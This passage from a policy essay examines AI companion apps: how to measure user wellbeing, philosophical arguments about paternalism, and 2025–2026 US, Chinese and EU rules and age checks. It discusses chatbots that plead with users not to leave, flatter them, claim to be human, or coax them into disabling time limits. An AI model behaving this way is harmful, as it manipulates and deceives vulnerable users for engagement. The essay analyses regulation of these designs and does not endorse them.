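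The best protection is to keep at least one measure out of training. A company could train on graded replies, then use the WHO-5 in a year-long comparison that includes people who have left the service. If the grades improved and the WHO-5 scores didn't, the company would know that the grades were no longer a good guide to wellbeing. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* similarly argues that companies must keep comparing predicted survey answers with real ones. Companies that optimise engagement face the same problem, but usually have no second measure to reveal it.

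Li and colleagues point out that averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If a new version raises wellbeing by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers it by 20 for the other 2%, the average still rises by 0.58. Counting the people whose scores drop by 20 or more would help, but some scores drop that far by chance. If random changes have a standard deviation of 10, about 2.3% of users' scores would drop that far without the new version and 2.8% with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 17,000 people in each group. Li and colleagues also warn that poorly designed searches for harmed subgroups produce false findings, so a company should decide in advance which groups it is worried about.

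Measuring wellbeing properly also requires intimate data. To follow the woman's progress, a company would have to link her survey answers to her late nights over many months, which would give it a record of when she is loneliest. It could use that record to decide when to offer her a subscription. Simulated users avoid this problem, but they have no wellbeing to measure. A compromise is to study volunteers for a fixed period and then delete the links between their records. The company would not need to monitor everyone, since the earlier example needed 6,300 answers in each group, a tiny fraction of a large app's users.

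Whoever picks the measure also imposes a view of how people should live. ImpactBench counts pet names and expressions of love as failures, but an adult who has chosen a romance with an AI character may want both. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge such disputes, and ask when proper affirmation becomes harmful flattery. Experts don't settle these disputes, since on four criteria that several of them rated, any two agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion.

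One reply is that a company can't avoid choosing a measure. If it counts minutes, it treats a longer evening as a better one, and few users would accept that if asked. Companies could start with less disputed outcomes, such as whether people sleep enough and can stop when they mean to, and leave affection out of the measure. Or they could let users choose. The woman might ask the app to count the nights she is in bed by eleven, and Martin might prefer it to count evenings with friends, or nothing.

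Letting users choose would not remove the harm of changing a product they already love. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some people grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. Some users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed felt stigmatised by safety features. A company that made its characters less affectionate might see its emotional reliance scores improve the same day, but it would learn about the grief only if it also asked users.

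## When may outsiders restrict an adult's private use?

A company that makes its characters less affectionate is changing only its own product, and adults who preferred the old characters can look elsewhere. They can't if a legislature orders every company to make the same change. Suppose a law closed all companion apps at eleven every night. The woman who meant to stop at eleven might be glad. Martin would approve of the law during the day but object to it at midnight. A nurse who gets home at 1 a.m. would lose the app at the only time she uses it.

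A law is paternalistic when it interferes with people's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Many limits are not paternalistic. A user who locks his own app consents to the lock, and a ban on sexual deepfakes protects the people in the pictures. The dispute is about cases where an adult wants to use a product, the use harms nobody else directly, and outsiders still want to stop or change it.

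### Mill, Feinberg and voluntary choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. Friends may warn him or beg him to stop, but they may not force him for his own good. Mill excluded children from this principle. He thought that adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and that a majority tends to enforce its own tastes when it judges purely personal conduct. He also thought people learn how to live well partly by trying unusual ways of living, and a long relationship with an AI character is an unusual way of living.

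The argument from knowledge is weaker for a product that learns. A company that has tested farewell messages on a million people may know better than Martin which one will keep him up, even though he knows far more than any official about his job and his loneliness.

Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man knows the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross.

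The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may stop a person from harming himself only when his choice is substantially involuntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows the state to override fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard. "Soft" describes the condition for interfering, not the amount of force, and the passer-by at the bridge may have to use a good deal of it.

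Ignorance, pressure and impaired judgement all make a choice less voluntary, and Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary when the harm was graver or harder to undo. If someone stays up late because he believes his AI partner lies awake missing him, a soft paternalist would correct the belief and leave him alone if he still chose to stay up. Someone who stops taking medication because a chatbot has convinced him he is a prophet is in much greater danger and less able to judge, so the case for stepping in is far stronger.

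Martin is closer to the first man. He is sober, he knows what the app is, and he can make up for one late night. His tiredness is a reason to think his choice is less voluntary, and a long record of failed attempts to stop would be a stronger one. A twenty-minute pause at eleven might be justified to find out whether he means to carry on, but closing the app until morning would be hard to defend on Feinberg's terms.

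A legislature, though, can't interview Martin and has to write one rule for everybody. If 5% of users keep using the media against their own wishes, a curfew restricts 19 people who are choosing freely for each person it might help. For those 19, the curfew is hard paternalism, whatever the lawmakers intended.

### Privacy, expression and past panics

Enforcing a limit on private use requires monitoring it. A curfew on a downloaded model, for example, would need software on the user's own laptop to report him or lock him out, which is a serious intrusion even if he has nothing to hide. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for possessing obscene films at home. Two years later it confirmed that governments could still punish distributors. This distinction between possession and distribution is hard to apply to private media that a company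 generates on request, because the company distributes each item to one person as soon as it is generated.

Free expression protects readers as well as writers, and a story written by software may still matter deeply to the person who reads it. It is unsettled how far American law protects chatbot output. In May 2025, in a case about a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) bases its constitutional analysis on two main harms, non-consensual sexual images and political misinformation. Both hurt people other than the user, so the arguments for restricting them don't easily apply to a romance that one consenting adult reads alone.

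Regulators often try to avoid free-speech problems by targeting design rather than content. That works reasonably well for autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content. It works less well for chatbots, where the feature that keeps someone from leaving may be something the chatbot says, such as a plea to stay. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, a lawyer's comment on California's new rules, Parsons (2026) expects several groups to bring First Amendment challenges if states pass stricter AI laws.

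The history of moral panics is another reason for caution. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Publishers adopted a strict code that year. Many distributors refused comics without its seal, so adults lost horror and crime comics too. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley showed that Wertham had altered and misrepresented his evidence. The Supreme Court recalled the comics scare in 2011 when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

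The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, sees the same pattern now. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, urges lawmakers to avoid moral panic and to stop repeating an "addiction" narrative borrowed from debates about social media. Yankouskaya (2025) also questions whether fears of AI addiction are well founded.

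But some alarms were right. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), an opinion piece by a researcher, points out that tobacco companies knew smoking was addictive and harmful while publicly denying it. Past panics are a good reason to distrust warnings based mainly on the newness of a medium, but they don't show whether a particular trial or set of company records is sound. Ambrose accepts that suicides among young chatbot users show a need for effective rules for children.

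### Coercion, nudges and taxes

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that psychologists have found people reason badly in predictable ways, so leaving them to their mistakes doesn't help them. She would ban cigarettes, but she doesn't want the state to choose people's goals. She would allow coercion only if the activity conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would achieve the same result more efficiently.

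An 11 p.m. curfew on companion apps fails these tests on present evidence. Many users have no goal that conflicts with a late conversation, some would switch to a general chatbot or a video feed, and nobody has shown that a curfew would improve their sleep. A rule that an app must close when the user says goodbye does much better, since it burdens users very little and conflicts with few people's aims. Conly's theory would therefore restrict private media less than her willingness to ban cigarettes suggests. Her critics would reply that the officials applying it make mistakes as predictably as users do.

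Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would influence people's choices without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), they define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Similarly, a companion app could go quiet at midnight unless the user had changed the setting.

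Thaler and Sunstein argue that someone has to choose a default, so a neutral design is often impossible. An app that sets no time limit still has a default, because the company has decided that conversations continue until the user ends them. This argument gives weaker support for letting the government choose, since one mandatory default would replace the variety that competing companies might offer. Companion apps can also undermine nudges in a way that pension forms can't, because a character could affectionately ask the user to turn off a setting that ends conversations at midnight.

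Economists have proposed a third approach, taxing the harm people do to their future selves. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi developed it for smoking in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). Such taxes usually make people pay for harm they do to others. Gruber and Kőszegi added the future harm to smokers themselves, which smokers undervalue when they choose to smoke, and estimated that this alone could justify a tax of a dollar or more per packet.

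The calculation is simple for a single evening. If a person counts only a fraction *β* of a future harm, the tax that makes up the difference is:

tax = (1 − *β*) × future harm

Martin values a late conversation at 6 and the next day's tiredness at −8, with *β* at 0.5. At eleven he ignores half of the harm, so the tax is 0.5 × 8 = 4. After subtracting the tax and the half of the harm he does count, the conversation is worth 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 to him. This is the same value he would get by counting all of the harm without the tax, and he goes to bed.

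A second user counts the harm in full but gets 9 from the conversation. Without the tax, staying up is worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her, so she is right to do it. With the tax it is worth −3, so she stops and loses 1. Martin gains 2 by stopping. In this example, the tax does more good than harm only if more than a third of users resemble Martin. The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that real users' self-control problems also differ widely.

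The tax also puts what Martin wants at noon above what he wants at midnight, when the dispute is about which preference should count. Mill objected that taxing a product just to discourage its use is a partial prohibition, although he accepted that a government that needs revenue may choose to tax things people can do without. A tax on late-night minutes would also require a record of when people talk to their companions, fall hardest on the isolated people who talk the most, and not reach free models that people run at home.

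### How much of "digital heroin" is analogy?

Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious proposal aimed at this technology in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*. They want strong government oversight similar to existing controls on addictive substances, particularly for minors. They argue that as generation speeds up, a system will be able to adjust its output within seconds of a user's reaction. A company that wants to maximise engagement will then be able to produce compulsive use on a scale not seen before, a prospect they call "digital heroin". They propose measures including an official label for addictive systems, audits, features that deliberately slow people down, and age-based protections.

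Part of this argument does not depend on an analogy, because a shorter feedback loop gives a system more chances to learn what holds a person's attention. Chatbots already work this way. For video this is still a forecast, since Kuaishou's system took about three minutes to make one clip.

The claim that media fitted more closely to its user will cause severe addiction depends heavily on comparison. Khraishi and colleagues draw on clinical observations of social media use and on studies of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Social media is a reasonable comparison but a different product. The dopamine studies can't establish that personalised media would be severely addictive, because food, music and winning money engage the same system without turning most people into addicts.

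Heroin is a poor comparison in several ways. An overdose can stop a person's breathing, and someone who quits after heavy use becomes physically ill. Private media have no known equivalent of either. The relation between dose and dependence may also differ, as the British trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested. In the Pondering AI podcast interview *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, the researcher notes that definitions of addiction usually require both recurring behaviour and negative consequences. Mahari finds it easy to see how hyper-personalised content could produce recurring behaviour. Showing negative consequences requires evidence about what happens to users. Some people report serious consequences, but nobody knows how many.

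Even a good analogy with addictive substances would not settle which rules to adopt, because governments ban heroin, license the sale of alcohol and do not restrict coffee. The measures that Khraishi and colleagues propose look more like the rules for tobacco or gambling. Gambling is probably the best comparison, because it can ruin people without their taking any substance. Many countries let adults gamble but license the operators and allow gamblers to bar themselves from gambling.

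Khraishi and colleagues could reply that waiting for proof of harm was a terrible policy with tobacco. That is a fair point, and it favours acting early with measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as audits and user-set locks. Restricting what adults may use would require evidence about how severe the harm is, and the paper relies almost entirely on analogy to establish severity.

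### Is it paternalistic to regulate the provider?

Many people who dislike paternalism still want to regulate companion apps. They argue that a law against manipulative design restricts a company that is exploiting its customers, so the harm is no longer purely self-regarding. Mill made a similar argument about alcohol. He thought adults should be free to drink, but he called the dealers' interest in promoting intemperance a real evil that justified restrictions on their trade.

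In "Paternalism" (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin showed why the argument isn't always enough. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who could avoid the harm by not smoking. It also takes away something the smokers chose. Dworkin called such a ban impure paternalism because it restricts people other than those it is meant to protect.

The argument from provider design is strongest when users haven't agreed to a feature and wouldn't want it if they understood it. For example, the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the conversation without giving them more enjoyment. A law against such replies would take away very little that users want. The same is true of a law against lies, such as a character's claim to be a real woman in Leeds.

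Restricting warmth in chatbots is harder to justify. People in the British trial were sadder to part from relationship-seeking chatbots, but many adults want a warm character and know what they are getting. Banning warmth would overrule those adults, even if only companies were fined.

Longer use alone can't show that a company is exploiting anyone, because many ordinary features that prolong use can also help the user. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes how suggested prompts, autocomplete and recommended follow-up questions make it easier to continue, and how people tend to take the easiest path. These features may keep Martin typing at midnight, but they also save a man with a broken boiler from having to work out what to ask next.

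One useful test is whether an adult can still get the feature by asking for it. Suppose a law bans characters from begging users to stay when they say goodbye, but only as a default, so the woman with the companion app can still choose a character who does this. That law stops the company from making the choice for her, whereas under a complete ban lawmakers would make it for her. The option would have to be in the settings, outside the story, because otherwise the character could ask her to switch it on.

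The argument that a company chooses the model's goal and profits from heavy use can't justify restricting a man who downloads a free model, trains it on his own ratings and runs it offline. He chose the goal himself, and nobody earns anything when he stays up late using it. A rule for developers could still correct a fault that the model had before he downloaded it, but it wouldn't cover what he adds through training. To restrict him, the state would have to show that his choices aren't voluntary or openly defend hard paternalism, which restricts voluntary choices for a person's own good.

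This man's lost sleep is a harm to himself, even if it could be described as exploiting the person he will be tomorrow morning. If his future self counted as another person, every self-regarding harm would be a harm to others, and Mill's principle would no longer protect anything.

A hobbyist who gives away a model tuned to be clingy is one intermediate case. He is a second party, but he has no revenue to protect. If he describes the model honestly, the people who download it have chosen a clingy model, and the case for stopping him from sharing it is hardly stronger than the case for stopping them from using it.

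### Whom do current rules protect?

Most of the new American rules protect minors from design features, but they protect adults mainly against deception and during a crisis. European and Chinese regulators go further to protect adults.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What it assumes about adults |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | All users | They need reminders and help in a crisis, then may carry on |
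| New York's ban on twelve features, in force from 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | They can handle the features once they have passed an age check |
| California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | They should know that they are talking to AI, but don't need reminders to take a break |
| California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026 | Minors | They need no further protection |
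| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | They may become dependent and need the provider to step in |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Everyone | They can choose for themselves unless a technique impairs their decisions and causes significant harm |

New York has two laws. The earlier one, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking, direct users to crisis services, and interrupt extended use with regular notices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not give to minors:

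- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
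- any other simulation of companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation
- promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material

These rules extend beyond companion apps to generative AI that holds a conversation and adapts to the user, with exceptions such as customer service bots that can't discuss other topics. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. A court may also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

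Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). She asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her worry is reasonable. If a 17-year-old writes that she failed a test and the chatbot asks how she is feeling, lawyers could argue about whether that question goes beyond a direct response.

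There is good evidence for some of the twelve features, including flattery, which can make people more certain that they are in the right. The evidence on memory is much weaker, since remembering earlier conversations made little difference to liking or health in the British trial. But that trial studied adults, and lawmakers may reasonably be more cautious with children.

California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, lost protections for adults during drafting. The July 2025 version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving any user rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. It would also have required regular independent audits. Trade groups including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry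 Association opposed the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has neither the limits on engagement nor the audits.

For adults, SB 243 retains only a notice that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law does almost nothing for the woman with the companion app, who isn't suicidal and knows that her character is software. The July draft might have required her provider to rethink a reward for continued conversation like the one Chai Research published.

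California brought back audits in 2026, but only for children's safety. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) gives the official digest of the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. The law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. From 1 July 2027, operators must instead assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent child-safety audits. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can sue, and their parents can sue on their behalf.

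The law also sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the law. Parsons offers a commercial reason for such support, saying that companies that spend money on safety prefer their rivals to face the same requirements.

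Adults could still benefit indirectly if an auditor finds that a chatbot manipulates teenagers and the company responds by changing the model that everyone uses. But the company could instead satisfy the auditor by building a separate version for teenagers and leaving the adult version unchanged.

Other states have made similar choices. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws passed by September, including SB 243 and New York's earlier law. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take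 effect in 2027.

A few states go further for adults. Washington requires operators to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several states forbid operators to let a chatbot pose as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends this to lawyers and dietitians. These rules fit soft paternalism well, because someone who mistakes a chatbot for a therapist isn't making an informed choice.

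China's internet regulator proposed much closer supervision in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI. Under the draft, providers may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They must remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when they find extreme emotions or addiction. They must also let users leave when they ask to, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Enforcing the exit rule requires only checking how the app behaves, but assessing dependence requires the provider to monitor every adult's emotional state, which could create the intimate record that many users fear.

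Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, describes the first ban as covering intended subliminal techniques, but the ban also covers subliminal techniques that have the prohibited effect unintentionally.

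This is close to Feinberg's position, since the ban depends on an impaired decision and a serious harm. The ban may also be hard to apply. A farewell reply that keeps someone for about another minute is manipulative but hardly a significant harm. The Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could consider the combined effect of a year of such replies, but it would need evidence that nobody outside the company is likely to have.

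Europe's rules on addictive design mostly concern social media. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act, and it mentioned the wellbeing of vulnerable adults as well as minors. The Commission has also announced plans for a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design. *Brainrot* notes that most policy proposals against social media addiction leave out AI services. Even ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may not cover private conversations.

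### Verdicts and suits

Courts can change products without a legislature. In 2026 Meta and YouTube lost what Claims Journal calls a landmark trial over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a young woman who had started using the platforms as a child, challenged the design of the products. Such a verdict holds a company responsible for harm that came about through a user's own repeated choices. It offers limited help to Martin, because he signed up as an adult and knew what he was buying, and the company could argue in court that he chose to stay up.

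Damages also leave adults freer than a ban does, at least at first. A jury verdict against Meta doesn't require anyone to stop scrolling. But a company facing thousands of similar claims may redesign its product for everyone, without giving adults who liked the old version a say.

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Levy, they accuse the company of hurting children with ChatGPT and of deceiving adults. Protecting adults from deception is much less contested than protecting them from overuse. If OpenAI misled people about what its chatbot could do to them, correcting that would help them choose without overriding their choices. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

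### What age checks do to adults

A rule that applies only to children can still affect every adult, because a company has to find out who is a child. The clearest example is New York's new law, which lets an operator offer the twelve features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that they aren't one. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, most companion laws apply their rules for minors only when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, while New York effectively requires operators to check.

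The woman with the companion app told her character about a job interview, and the next night it asked how the interview had gone. If she lived in New York, from January her provider would have to check her age before allowing that question, because it draws on personal information from an earlier session. Until the check, the character also could not flatter her or imply that they had a relationship. If she refused the check, she would have to use something close to the children's version.

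The law limits how intrusive the age check can be. Until the state's detailed regulations are in force, operators must offer more than one method and delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it. At least one method must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Anonymity isn't guaranteed, because a face scan could work without an ID but still reveal who the user is. An operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

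A face-scan check is probably a minor nuisance for most people. It matters more to someone whose AI companion is the one place where nobody knows who they are, such as a gay man in a hostile family. He may doubt that the company will delete his scan, and he can't easily verify that it does. The check doesn't forbid him from using the companion, but if he stays away because of it, the effect on him is the same as a ban.

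American courts may accept the burden that age checks place on adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites and treated that burden as incidental. But the case concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from minors. A chatbot that offers an opinion or remembers that a user had a sad week is very different from such material, so the ruling may not support all twelve of New York's prohibitions.

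California's social media law raises the same problem. It requires platforms to either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or keep those users off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a complete ban for under-16s. Another law in the same package expands age-checking requirements, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

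Ambrose would avoid checking everyone's age. Under ITIF's proposal, a parent setting up a device could mark it as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark. Adults would not have to do anything or hand over any data. ITIF also opposes legal time limits and would rather have companies give parents good controls. The proposal would miss children whose parents never set the mark or who borrow an unmarked phone, and those may be the children with the least supervision. New York's method would catch more of them, but it would require millions of adults to prove their age before a chatbot could remember their earlier conversations.
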